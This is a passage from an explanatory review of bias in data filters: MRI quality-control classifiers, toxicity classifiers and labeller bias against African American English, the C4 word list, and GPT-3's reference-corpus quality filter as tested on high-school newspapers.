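The volunteers' ratings predicted the experts' ratings less well than the automated measurements did, but they contained information the measurements lacked. The decision trees that used both sources had an average kappa of 0.74 with the experts, higher than any expert's average with the other five. Richie-Halford and colleagues acknowledge that this is unsurprising, because they had fitted the trees to match the experts. The network trained to copy the trees did nearly as well, and its training data excluded the 200 participants the experts had rated.

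### What the attributions showed

The team used SHAP to see which automated measurements the trees relied on. The similarity between images taken with neighbouring scanner settings had the highest average contribution (0.67), followed by the largest sudden head movement (0.35) and the number of damaged slices (0.29). An expert would accept all three as relevant to quality.

Image dimensions and voxel size (a voxel is a three-dimensional pixel) contributed nothing, although they might have revealed which scanner was used. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only about 5 per cent of scans differed from the usual settings at their site, which left the trees little variation to learn from.

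A measure of how well neighbouring fibres line up is an example of the difficulty with overlapping features. It contributed 0.04 when the trees also had the volunteers' ratings and 0.38 when they did not. The volunteers judged coloured maps of fibre direction, so their ratings probably contained much of the same information.

For the neural network, the team used integrated gradients, which adds up the slopes of the score along a path from a black image to the real one and assigns each voxel its share. They present maps for four participants, with one correct pass, one correct fail, one wrong pass and one wrong fail. In the correct pass, the evidence lay along known fibre bundles throughout the brain. In the correct fail, it came mostly from an image with bands caused by movement. In the wrong pass, voxels outside the brain counted as much as those in the major bundles.

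Richie-Halford and colleagues read the maps as a sign that the network uses sensible features, but they call the analysis, which covers only four scans, preliminary and qualitative. The maps also show only which regions affect the score, so they could highlight the white matter whether the network penalises blurred fibres or small, young brains. The possible bias against young brains is worth checking because the network's scores rise with age (a correlation of 0.31). Younger children move more in scanners, which probably explains much of this, but the maps can't show how much. Comparing the scores of younger and older children who moved equally little would be a better test.

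The network also transferred poorly between sites. In one trial, the team trained it on two sites and tested it on a third. It ranked the new scans well, with an AUC of 0.93, but its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on good and bad scans) was only 65 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The cut-off between good and bad scans was in the wrong place. Rating a small sample at the new site and resetting the cut-off might solve this, as Esteban and colleagues suggest for MRIQC. A network trained at one site and tested on the other two did worse, with an AUC of 0.79 and a balanced accuracy of 57 per cent.

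The filter was useful within its own dataset. Poor scans can make a child's white matter look older than it is, and a model that predicted age from the scans improved sharply once the team removed the 200 participants with the lowest scores. Stricter cut-offs brought smaller gains, until too few participants remained to train the model well.

### Rejections of ageing brains

In *Scalable quality control on processing of large diffusion-weighted and structural magnetic resonance*, Kim, Gao and colleagues (2025) give some reason to worry that MRIQC's classifier responds to anatomy as well as image quality. They ran it on 1,560 scans from a study that enrolled adults in midlife, many of whom had a parent with Alzheimer's disease. It rejected five scans, four of which a human rater had passed. All four showed traits typical of ageing brains, such as large ventricles (the fluid-filled spaces inside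 the brain). The fifth showed motion, as did one scan that the rater rejected and the classifier accepted.

Large ventricles could plausibly have caused the four mistaken rejections, because they hold more fluid, which changes the tissue fractions and reduces the overlap with a standard brain, and the classifier learned from a collection that contained few old people. But four scans are weak evidence. With only five rejections, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the share that are mistaken runs from 28 to 99 per cent. The evidence for a link to ageing is weaker still, because it depends on how many of the 1,555 accepted scans also had large ventricles. If half of them did, four scans picked at random would all have them about one time in sixteen. One person also supplied every human verdict, in 10 minutes and 36 seconds, or about 0.4 seconds per scan. Kim and colleagues rechecked the rejected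 scans and judged those four acceptable, but the fast first pass could easily have missed other bad scans.

Raw agreement can also mislead when few scans are rejected. The classifier and the rater gave the same verdict on 99.7 per cent of scans, but because both passed nearly everything, chance alone would have produced 99.55 per cent agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.28.

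A larger comparison gave a similar figure. Bhalerao, Gillis and colleagues (2025), in *Automated quality control of T1-weighted brain MRI scans for clinical research datasets*, collected 2,438 scans of people with an average age of 71, some healthy and some with conditions such as dementia or Parkinson's disease. Kappa with visual checks was 0.30 for MRIQC and 0.28 for CAT12, another widely used tool. MRIQC passed 91.8 per cent of the scans and the human raters passed 92.9 per cent, but they often rejected different scans. The kappa and pass rates imply that MRIQC rejected only about 38 per cent of the scans the raters rejected, and that about two thirds of the scans it rejected were ones the raters had passed.

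The classifier was not consistently stricter than the raters, as would be expected if it simply penalised old or diseased brains. It passed 80 per cent of scans from memory-clinic patients, against the raters' 90 per cent, but 91 per cent of scans in a Parkinson's study, against the raters' 85 per cent. Some of this variation may come from the raters, since different people had judged each dataset by different standards. For one large collection, the original analysts had graded scans from 1 to 4 and treated 3 as acceptable, but Bhalerao and colleagues counted a 3 as a rejection. The low kappa therefore reflects inconsistent human standards as well as the tools' mistakes.

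Bhalerao and colleagues then trained a new classifier on most of these scans, using the measurements from both tools. On the remaining 483, its balanced accuracy was 86.6 per cent for patients and 88.3 per cent for controls. The similar figures are weak evidence that the classifier wasn't using signs of disease as a shortcut for judging scan quality. But the test set contained only 19 rejected scans from patients and 14 from controls, so one more or fewer correct rejection would shift either figure by more than the gap between them. When the team left out whole sites, average balanced accuracy was 78.2 per cent.

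### When scan quality differs by diagnosis

A filter can change a study's findings if it removes more people from one group than from another. Bedford, Ortiz-Rosa and colleagues examined this in *The impact of quality control on cortical morphometry comparisons in autism* (2023), using an enlarged version of the ABIDE collection with 1,060 autistic people and 1,166 controls. Two raters scored ten pictures of each brain for visible motion and for errors in FreeSurfer's outline of the cortex. The autistic group's scans were, on average, 0.27 standard deviations lower in quality.

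If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a difference of that size means a threshold that removes 20 per cent of the controls will remove about 28 per cent of the autistic participants.

Before correction for scan quality, autistic people appeared to have thinner cortex than controls in a few small regions and thicker cortex in a few others. Poor scans make the cortex look thinner in most places, so a group with more poor scans could seem to have thinner cortex even if the brains were the same. When Bedford and colleagues excluded the worst scans, leaving 1,727 people, none of the thinner regions remained statistically significant, but some of the thicker ones did.

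The method of correction also affected the result. When the team kept all the scans and included quality as a variable in the statistical model, nearly all the thinning disappeared again. But this analysis also found thicker cortex in the superior temporal gyrus, a region above the ear where earlier studies had reported it, which excluding scans had not shown. Exclusion leaves fewer people in whom to detect a difference, and those who remain may not represent the group. If the autistic people who find it hardest to lie still also differ in other ways, a strict filter will underrepresent those differences in the sample.

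The difference in quality could be real, or the raters could have been harsher on autistic people's scans. Several facts suggest it is real. The team scrambled the file names and shuffled the pictures, so the raters could not tell from the labels whose brain they were seeing. Autistic participants also scored lower on two further sets of human ratings and on two automated measures, by 0.14 to 0.29 standard deviations. One of the automated measures, the Euler number, is calculated from the number of holes and other defects in FreeSurfer's surface, without human judgement.

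Because the names were scrambled, the raters could not have been prejudiced by a diagnosis, but they could still have reacted to anatomy. If autistic people's brains tend to have some feature that looks like an error to a rater, or that FreeSurfer handles badly, both kinds of score would fall even for a perfectly sharp scan. The raters also agreed only moderately, with six of them reaching a reliability of 0.68 on a subset of 50 people. Random disagreement like this would make a difference between the groups harder to detect but would not create one.

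An independent record of movement would help to separate the explanations. A camera could supply it, or another scan from the same session that tracks the head over time. Researchers could then fit

rating = a + b × movement + c × diagnosis

where c is the difference in ratings between autistic people and controls who moved equally. If c is close to zero, movement accounts for the gap. If it is clearly negative on a scale where higher means better, either the raters are responding to something else about the brains or the scans differ in a real way that movement misses. An imprecise record of movement would also leave part of a real difference in c, so a small remainder would not prove bias.

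Repeated scans of the same person give a cleaner comparison because the anatomy stays constant while the quality changes. The MR-ART dataset, which Bhalerao and colleagues used as an extra test, contains 148 still and 288 motion-affected scans of the same young adults. A similar dataset that included autistic people and controls would show whether raters give both groups the same marks when their scans are equally still. It would be cheaper to add the same artificial blur to sharp scans from both groups, but the blur would have to resemble real movement.

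If the difference in scan quality is real, researchers should correct for quality or exclude the bad scans, and report how many people each group loses. If the difference comes from the raters, excluding low-rated scans discards good scans of autistic people, and a classifier trained on the ratings will do the same in every dataset it filters. Researchers would then need to have the scans rated again before training a filter on them.

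## Toxicity filters and the bias of the people who labelled the text

Whether a sentence is offensive depends partly on the reader, unlike whether a brain scan is blurred. A toxicity filter scores each text for hateful, abusive or obscene content and removes those above a threshold. Developers often train one on crowd workers' ratings of short posts. If the intended criterion is harm to other people, a post's dialect shouldn't affect its score. But a labeller who doesn't know the dialect may take a friendly phrase for an insult, and a filter trained on such labels will make the same mistake across billions of pages.

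### How labeller bias reaches the filtered data

Training on yes-or-no labels pushes a classifier's score for a text x towards the probability that a labeller would flag it. Suppose labellers flag every toxic text and also a fraction b(x) of harmless texts like x. The classifier then learns

P(flag | x) = P(toxic | x) + b(x) × P(harmless | x)

If b is 4 per cent for every text, harmless texts score slightly too high but the ranking stays the same. If b is higher in one dialect, and the words reveal the dialect, the classifier learns to score that dialect higher. It doesn't need a concept of dialect to do this, because certain spellings and phrases predict flags. If tired labellers flag more posts late in the evening, however, the classifier averages over the effect, because nothing in the text reveals when it was labelled.

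Random labelling mistakes also mostly cancel out. In *Who Said What* (2017), Guan, Gulshan and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits after changing half of the training labels to random wrong digits. Its error rate on correctly labelled test images rose only from 1.01 to 2.29 per cent. With 80 per cent of the labels wrong, the error rate was still only 8.23 per cent, because the right digit kept 20 per cent of the labels while each wrong digit got about 9 per cent. A classifier can therefore be far more accurate than its labellers, but Guan and colleagues say this is true only if the labellers' errors are random. If the labellers had always mistaken one style of 7 for a 1, the network would have learned to do the same.

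In an invented example of how systematic labelling errors affect a dataset, dialect A makes up 90 per cent of a corpus and dialect B the other 10 per cent, and 10 per cent of the text in each is toxic. Labellers flag all the toxic text, but also 4 per cent of the harmless text in A and 20 per cent of the harmless text in B. A filter copies their labels perfectly.

| | Dialect A | Dialect B |
|---|---|---|
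| Toxic text removed, as a share of the dialect | 10% | 10% |
| Harmless text removed, as a share of the dialect | 0.90 × 4% = 3.6% | 0.90 × 20% = 18% |
| Total removed | 13.6% | 28% |
| Share of the removed text that was harmless | 26% | 64% |

Dialect B's share of what remains is

(0.10 × 0.72) / (0.10 × 0.72 + 0.90 × 0.864) = 8.5%

so it has lost about a seventh of its place in the corpus, although it was no more toxic than A.

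The filter would agree with 100 per cent of the held-out labels, because the same people flagged the same kinds of harmless text there. Yet it would be wrong on 5 per cent of the corpus. A better filter that removed only the toxic text would match the held-out labels 95 per cent of the time, so a developer who chose between the two on held-out agreement would pick the biased one. Choosing this way is normal. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open multilingual language model, describes training toxicity classifiers on annotated text and keeping the versions with the best held-out accuracy. Only fresh labels, from other people or from the same people with better information, would expose a bias that the original labellers share.

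### What a threshold does to borderline posts

Real classifiers can't copy every verdict, because labellers disagree about similar posts, and applying a threshold to the classifier's scores can then make the bias larger. Suppose, in a second invented case, that labellers flag 30 per cent of borderline posts in dialect A and 55 per cent of equally borderline posts in dialect B, and that nothing else in the text predicts which posts they flag. An accurate classifier scores all the borderline posts in A at 0.30 and all those in B at 0.55. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter removes none of A's borderline posts and all of B's, so a gap of 25 percentage points in the labellers' flag rates becomes a gap of 100 points in the filter's removal rates.

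Majority voting causes some of this widening before training starts. If five labellers judge each post independently at those rates, at least three of them will flag 16 per cent of the posts in A and 59 per cent of those in B, a gap of 43 percentage points. Adding more labellers per post widens the gap further.

Removing a fixed share of documents avoids the cut-off at 0.5 but doesn't remove the bias. *Apertus* dropped the 5 per cent of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages. A separate quota for each language stops the filter from removing a far larger share of Polish documents than Dutch ones. But each quota covers all dialects of a language together, so a dialect with inflated scores will still lose a larger share of its documents than the others.

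### Labels on African American English

The best-known evidence concerns African American English (AAE), a group of dialects with their own grammar and vocabulary that are common among Black Americans. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of tweets widely used to train hate-speech detectors. At least three crowd workers had labelled each of the 25,000 tweets in the first collection as hate speech, offensive or neither. Five workers had labelled each of the 100,000 tweets in the second. A separate model estimated from each tweet's words how likely it was to be AAE. The estimate correlated at 0.42 with the "offensive" label in the first collection and at 0.35 with the "abusive" label in the second.

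The correlations don't prove that the labellers were biased. The first collection came from searching Twitter for terms in a hate speech database, which would find AAE tweets containing reclaimed slurs more readily than other AAE tweets. The behaviour of a classifier trained on these labels is more informative.

| Result on held-out tweets, first collection | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
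| Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Tweets labelled non-offensive that the classifier called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |

The classifier was accurate for AAE because nearly all the AAE tweets in the collection had the "offensive" label. An auditor who compared only accuracy would conclude that it worked better for AAE. The two figures for AAE imply that at most about one tweet in eight lacked the label, and the classifier got nearly half of those wrong. The labellers had not called these tweets offensive, so the classifier added these false alarms itself, much as the threshold did in the invented case. They do not include any harmless tweets that the labellers themselves had flagged.

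Sap and colleagues also ran the classifier on tweets without toxicity labels. It gave AAE tweets an average 38.7 per cent probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5 per cent for White-aligned ones. Among people who had stated their race in a survey, the gap was smaller, at 20.0 per cent for Black authors and 13.5 per cent for white authors. Reading these gaps as bias requires assuming that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects. The researchers make this assumption and admit that checking it would take a deep understanding of how each community uses profanity.

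Counterfactual pairs don't need that assumption. Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's sister company Jigsaw, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6 per cent and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95 per cent. In African American English (AAE), the two sentences mean the same thing and neither is an insult. That result might be acceptable if the designers wanted to remove all coarse words, but not if they wanted to remove abuse.

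In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found evidence of racial bias with every set. This makes it less likely that the bias comes only from one collection's search terms or one team's labels.

### Which labellers flag what

Two years later, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked who gives such ratings, and why. In their first study, 641 American crowd workers rated the same 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts were vulgar, five were in AAE and five were hostile to Black people without using slurs or swearwords. The workers then answered questions about their beliefs. In the second study, which was closer to an ordinary labelling project, 173 workers rated 571 posts, and each post received six ratings.

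Beliefs mattered most for the anti-Black posts. Workers who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated those posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation between workers. For the AAE posts the correlation was 0.09, which accounts for less than 1 per cent, and no belief in the study predicted how offensive workers found them. In the second study, where the posts could also contain swearing or slurs, conservative workers rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist, but the effects were modest.

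So these attitudes may affect what labellers let through more than what they wrongly flag. A filter trained on labels from people who rarely see text as racist will keep racist text, and an audit that examines only the removed pages will miss it. Perspective may have this problem. Its scores for anti-Black posts correlated more strongly with the ratings of workers who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of workers who scored low (0.17). The difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Sap and colleagues call this part of their work a pilot.

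### A word list with no labellers

A filter can remove far more of one dialect than another even if nobody labelled any text. When Google made C4, a large web dataset for training its T5 model, it deleted every page containing any word from a public list of "bad" words. The list was originally compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared the dataset with and without this step, which had reduced it from 395 million documents to 365 million. The filter removed 42 per cent of documents in African American English and 32 per cent in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent in White-aligned English.

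Much of what the filter removed was not what its users intended to remove. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by topic and found that only 31 per cent were in groups with largely sexual content. Others dealt with medicine, law or politics. In a small sample the researchers read themselves, 22 per cent of the removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" were harmless, some of them about same-sex marriage.

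This unequal removal cannot come from labeller bias, because the list was not learned from labels. It flags a page whenever a listed word appears, however the word is used. Unequal removal is therefore a reason to look for a cause, which may be the labels, the threshold or a rule that ignores context.

The figure of 42 per cent describes pages that a detector classed as AAE, and the rate for genuine AAE could be higher or lower. Dodge and colleagues identified AAE with a detector built from tweets, the same one Sap and colleagues had used in 2019. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, had three native speakers of AAE read C4 documents that the detector had picked out. The speakers found features of AAE in 45 per cent of the texts that the detector rated as 50 to 60 per cent likely to be AAE, but in only 23 per cent of those it rated above 90 per cent. Many of the rest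 were lists of search terms or names of rappers. Deas and colleagues did find that the word list made every grammatical feature of AAE they measured rarer, including the missing "is" in sentences like "he at home", so the filtering affected genuine AAE too. The list also removed some of the text it was meant to remove, since the native speakers judged more of the AAE texts inappropriate or stereotyped before the filtering than after it.

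### What recent audits find

The tweets, labels and word list in these studies are old, and developers now filter differently. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out*, read 55 technical reports on English language models and identified eight ways of keeping harmful text out of pretraining data, including toxicity classifiers, word lists and lists of banned websites. They found no description of such filtering for ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. They conclude that developers have lost interest in this step and now rely more on measures taken after pretraining. Few developers release the code for their filters, so outsiders usually can't test them.

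Stranisci and Hardmeier therefore tested seven filters they could run themselves. They took August 2024 samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and looked up the gender and origin of the people named in them. The table gives the share of mentions that six of the filters removed.

| Filter | Western men | Western women |
|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% |
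| profanity-check, a toxicity classifier used for a dataset called the Pile | 0.21% | 0.89% |
| fastText toxicity classifier used for a dataset called Dolma | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Quality classifier with Wikipedia as reference corpus | 15.1% | 12.7% |
| Quality classifier with OpenWebText as reference corpus | 44.6% | 33.1% |

The word list and all three toxicity classifiers removed women more often than men, but the classifiers removed so little that they barely changed the mix of people mentioned. With the fastText classifier, Western women's share of all mentions fell from 17.3 to 17.2 per cent. Some of the gap also reflects the filters' intended removal of sexual content, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women removed.

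The quality classifiers had much larger effects and removed men more often. They learned from reference corpora instead of toxicity ratings, and how such filters exclude particular groups is a separate problem. They cannot replace a toxicity filter, because the version trained on Wikipedia kept about 90% of the sentences that the other filters flagged as harmful.

The toxicity classifiers also differ in what they flag as toxic. Profanity-check flagged only 36 per cent of the sentences that the fastText classifier flagged. A team that picks one of them is therefore also choosing what counts as toxic, perhaps without meaning to.

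Two other studies support the suspicion that quality filters now matter more for minority language. Deas and colleagues ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web pages, and 13 of them were more likely to keep White-aligned English than AAE. They report only the direction of the difference, not how many pages each filter would remove, and they used the same detector. *SLAyiNG* (2025) looks at queer slang in the Dolma dataset. A language model trained on Dolma was worse at predicting slang terms whose example sentences had low quality scores, while toxicity scores made no significant difference. The researchers suspect the quality filters are responsible, but badly written sentences might be hard to predict regardless of how much slang the model had seen.

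Word lists still do damage where developers use them. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four pretraining filters (two word lists and two classifiers) and three guardrails, which are models that check prompts and answers while a chatbot is in use. The C4 word list flagged 76.8 per cent of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5 per cent of those that mentioned cisgender people. All three guardrails also flagged mentions of transgender people more often. These rates apply only to sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they are far higher than removal rates across the web would be. The C4 list flagged 99.3 per cent of sentences that mentioned Central Americans, while the two classifiers flagged 8.1 and 0.4 per cent. A rate that close to 100 per cent seems more likely to come from one listed word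 recurring on similar pages than from prejudice about the region, but that is a guess.

The clearest recent test of dialect itself comes from a related kind of filter, which screens requests to image generators. *Not Safe for All* (2026) describes rewriting prompts into several dialects while keeping their meaning, which makes them counterfactual pairs. One filter wrongly flagged 15.6 per cent of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4 per cent of the same prompts in AAE and 43.8 per cent in Chicano English. The rate hardly changed for Indian English and fell for Jamaican English. Another filter missed more toxic prompts when they were in dialect. So dialect changes the scores of current filters, but an auditor can't predict the direction without testing each one.

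Developers still have reason to filter toxic text. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), researchers removed the 3.4 per cent of sentences classed as toxic or hateful from a small model's training data. The model's measured bias fell significantly and its performance fell slightly. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences hurt performance just as much but didn't reduce bias to the same extent, so the benefit came from removing toxic text. An audit that counts only wrongly removed pages omits this benefit.

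### Better labels and their limits

One remedy is to keep track of who gave each label. Guan and colleagues did this with 126,522 photographs of the retina, which doctors had graded for an eye disease caused by diabetes. Two doctors gave the same image the same grade only 55 per cent of the time. The usual method trains a network to predict the doctors' average opinion. Guan and colleagues instead gave the network 31 outputs, one for each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 images and one for all the others combined. They then learned a weight for each output and added them up:

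prediction(x) = w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + … + w₃₁p₃₁(x)

where p₁(x) is the network's estimate of how the first doctor would grade image x, and the weights add up to 1. The error rate fell from 23.8 per cent with the usual method to 21.9 per cent with equal weights and 20.6 per cent with learned ones. These are errors against the consensus of three retina specialists, who discussed every disagreement and whose own grades were not in the training data. The improvement is therefore in accuracy, and not merely in agreement with the original doctors.

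The method deals well with a few unreliable labellers, but not with a bias that most labellers share, because it sets the weights by how well the outputs predict the other doctors' opinions. If nine labellers out of ten wrongly flag 20 per cent of the harmless posts in a dialect and the tenth flags 4 per cent, equal weights give a rate of 18.4 per cent, and learning the weights would probably raise it towards 20. With separate outputs, the designers can see that the tenth labeller differs, which a single averaged label would hide. They could then set the weights using a small set of posts judged by people who know the dialect.

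Recruiting more varied labellers helps less than one might expect. Sap and colleagues predicted that white workers would find AAE posts more offensive than Black workers would, but found no significant difference, so race was a poor guide to how someone would rate the dialect. Labellers who know the dialect can also be outvoted. Suppose people who don't know a harmless phrase flag it 60 per cent of the time and people who do know it flag it 5 per cent of the time. In a panel of five who don't know it, a majority will flag it 68 per cent of the time. Replacing one of them with someone who knows it lowers this only to 49 per cent. Sending posts in a dialect to people who use it would work better.

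Designers can also give labellers more context. In the 2019 study, Sap and colleagues collected new labels for 1,351 tweets from three separate groups of workers, with five labels per tweet in each group. One group saw only the tweet, another was told the tweet's likely dialect, and the third was asked to consider the author's likely race. Workers said that an AAE tweet could offend someone in 42.5 per cent of answers in the first group, 33.1 per cent in the second and 30.1 per cent in the third. Only the prompt about race made a significant difference to whether workers said the tweet offended them personally.

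The texts were identical, so the original labels had depended partly on what the labellers didn't know. But the lower figures aren't necessarily right. Three quarters of the workers were white, and the researchers point out that wanting not to seem prejudiced could have influenced their answers. Context also helps a filter only if it appears in the text. A reclaimed slur can be friendly from one speaker and hostile from another, and a classifier given only the words can't distinguish the two.

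### Error or different values

Calling a label biased assumes a clear criterion, and "toxic" is often too vague to be one. Two people can understand a post equally well and still disagree about whether it is acceptable. On this view, a conservative labeller who objects to swearing has made no mistake, and correcting the label would only replace one set of values with another. Sap and colleagues largely accept this. They asked labellers for their own perceptions instead of giving them a definition, and leave open whose perspective a toxicity classifier should represent.

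Some disagreements between labellers come from misunderstanding the text, and others come from different values. A labeller who reads "I saw his ass yesterday" as an insult has misunderstood the sentence, and if an explanation changes the label, the first label was an error. If the labeller understands the sentence and still objects, the disagreement is about values. The native speakers of African American English (AAE) who worked with Deas and colleagues largely agreed about the language but hardly at all about what was appropriate. Their kappa was 0.75 on whether a text contained features of AAE and 0.62 on whether a native speaker had written it, but only 0.19 on whether a language model ought to produce such text. More knowledge of the dialect would not settle that last disagreement.

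Even if every label expressed a legitimate value, the filter's decisions would still need to be justified. When 55 per cent of labellers object to a kind of post, a threshold of 0.5 removes all such posts and disregards the view of the other 45 per cent. Labellers may also have answered a different question from whether a text should be used for training. Someone can find a sentence offensive and still want a language model to learn from it, if only so that the model can recognise such language.

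Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each text in a sample, and what harm would follow from keeping or removing it. The students would have kept 88.5 per cent of the texts that the filters flagged. This figure overstates how often people would overrule these filters in general, because the sample deliberately included many texts for which automated systems gave conflicting results. The students also agreed only moderately with each other (kappa = 0.46), so a filter trained on either student's answers would still have applied judgements that the other did not always share.

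## Whose writing and images the GPT-3 and CLIP filters keep

Developers can train a filter on a trusted collection, or reference corpus, instead of having labellers judge individual items, as OpenAI did in 2020 for its language model GPT-3. This avoids disputes between labellers and misreadings of particular pages. However, the trusted collection may contain far more writing from some kinds of people than from others, and the filter may then favour writing by the same kinds of people on the rest of the web.

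### How the GPT-3 filter works

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes filtering 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl text down to 570 gigabytes. The filter selected pages by their similarity to "high-quality reference corpora", with the stated aim of improving the average quality of the data. The paper doesn't define quality any further.

The reference corpora were Wikipedia, a collection of books, and WebText, which consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. OpenAI trained a logistic regression to tell this text from a random sample of the crawl. It gives a page x the score

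s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …))

where each n is the number of times a certain word appears on the page, each w is a weight learned in training, and b is a constant. Words that are more common in the reference corpora tend to get positive weights. The filter receives nothing except these counts, so it can't check who wrote a page or whether its claims are true.

OpenAI didn't use a fixed threshold. It kept a page if a random number, drawn from a distribution that mostly produces small values, was greater than 1 − s. This works out as

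P(page kept) = 1 / (2 − s)^9

A page with a score of 1 always gets in, one with a score of 0.9 gets in 42 per cent of the time, and one with a score of 0.5 only 2.6 per cent of the time. Even a page with a score of 0 gets in about 1 time in 500. The randomness lets in some text that is unlike the reference corpora, but small differences in score still have a large effect. Raising a page's score from 0.90 to 0.95 raises its chance of getting in from 42 to 64 per cent.

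The exponent sets how strict the filter is. *The Pile* (2021), which describes an open dataset, copied the method with a fastText classifier and found that an exponent of 9 would keep 6 per cent of its crawl data, while an exponent of 3 would keep 24 per cent. It used 3 because that produced the amount of text needed, so the cut-off doesn't reflect a judgement about how much of the web was worth reading.

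### Rebuilding the filter

OpenAI released neither the filter nor its training data. For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) built a replica from the published description. They trained it on 80 million words each from Wikipedia, Books3 (a large collection of e-books) and OpenWebText (an open copy of WebText), and 240 million words from a September 2019 web crawl. Their version counts pairs of neighbouring words as well as single words.

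The replica correctly identified the source of 91.7 per cent of held-out documents. About 69 per cent came from the crawl, so always guessing "crawl" would have been right that often. The two sources are therefore easy to tell apart, but nobody rated the documents, so the accuracy figure doesn't measure how well the filter recognises good writing. An excellent page from the crawl counts as an error if the filter gives it a high score.

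The reference corpora also draw on a narrower range of sources and people than they appear to. In OpenWebText, 1 per cent of the websites supply 75 per cent of the documents, and the two largest sources are the BBC and the Guardian. Reddit's users, whose votes decided which pages were included, were 71 per cent male in 2016. Wikipedia's editors are also mostly men, and less likely to come from rural areas. Gururangan and colleagues therefore expected the filter to give lower scores to writing from poorer, rural and less educated places.

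### Scores for school newspapers

To test this, they needed similar texts from writers in known places. Many American schools publish a student newspaper online, and a school's location can be matched to census data. The team collected articles from newspapers that used the same website template, then limited the set to high schools, the years 2010 to 2019, and newspapers with at least 100 articles. This left 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools, with schools in every state.

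The articles generally scored lower than professional news, regardless of newspaper section. Individual scores varied widely. An interview with a student about to graduate, full of jokes and advice to younger pupils, scored 0.001, while a report on Nike's advertising campaign with the American footballer Colin Kaepernick scored 0.99.

The team then used a regression on 10,000 opinion pieces to estimate how the score varied with topic, pronouns and length, holding the others fixed in each case. A topic model had sorted the vocabulary into ten topics, and the regression compared each topic with food. The table gives the differences in points, where 100 points is the full range of the score.

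| Feature of the opinion piece | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| About Trump and the presidential election | +34.6 |
| About sports | +24.6 |
| About music | +11.3 |
| About school and college | −3.7 |
| About Christmas and holidays | −5.6 |
| Uses "I", "we", "you" or similar | −5.4 |
| Twice as long | +8.8 |

Together, the features accounted for 34 per cent of the variation in scores. The topics with large positive effects are ones that news sites and Wikipedia cover heavily. An essay about the school canteen therefore tends to score about 35 points lower than an equally well-written essay about the president.

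The second regression related the average score of each of 968 schools to facts about the school and its surroundings. Gururangan and colleagues also tried two other versions, one adding the school's racial make-up and the other adding the county's Republican vote share in 2016. An asterisk marks statistically significant differences.

| Comparison between schools | Main version | With race | With vote share |
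|---|---|---|---|
| County entirely rural, not entirely urban | −6.9* | −7.3* | −2.1 |
| All local adults have degrees, not none | +5.9* | +4.9* | +6.7* |
| Local home values twice as high | +1.0* | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Twice as many students | +0.6* | +0.5* | +0.6* |
| Public school, not private | +1.5* | +2.0* | +1.7* |

Each difference is modest, but they add up. For example, one school might be in an entirely urban county where 60 per cent of adults have degrees, and another in a county that is 80 per cent rural where 20 per cent do. If the first also has eight times as many students and is surrounded by homes worth eight times as much, the main version predicts a gap of about 13 points. Under OpenAI's rule for keeping pages, raising a page's score from 0.50 to 0.63 would more than double its chance of being kept.

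### What a regression on natural data can establish

The regression shows that, among these newspapers, writing from some kinds of places scores lower. Whatever the cause, a dataset built with the filter would contain less of that writing. In simple correlations, average scores also rose with the share of adults who had degrees (0.30) and with home values (0.27), and fell with the county's rural share (−0.30) and its Republican vote share (−0.33).

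It is much harder to say which of these facts about a place matters, because they are correlated. The rural difference is strongly significant in the main version but not when vote share is added, because rural counties tend to vote Republican. Gururangan and colleagues left vote share out of their main version because they considered wealth and geography more plausible influences on students' writing than their parents' politics. That judgement is reasonable, but it doesn't come from the data. Only education, school size and public status remained significant in all three versions.

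No version of the regression can show that the filter uses geography, because the filter never receives a school's location. Location can affect the score only through the text, and the school regression includes no measure of the text. Articles from urban schools might score higher because they are longer. If doubling an article's length adds 8.8 points, they would need to be only about 70 per cent longer to produce the whole rural gap of 6.9 points. Urban students might also write more about national politics, or they might have better teachers and write better articles. Nobody graded the articles, so the study can't distinguish a bias against rural subjects from a real difference in how well students wrote.

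The regression on opinion pieces comes closer to identifying what the filter responds to, since length and pronouns are at least properties of the text. But pieces with "I" in them probably differ from the rest in tone and vocabulary too, and the estimate for pronouns may include some of those differences. Counterfactual pairs would show whether the pronouns themselves affect the score. One could make edits like changing "I think the rule is unfair" to "The rule is unfair" across a few hundred articles and score both versions. This would take little compute, because the replica is public and scores a page in a fraction of a second.

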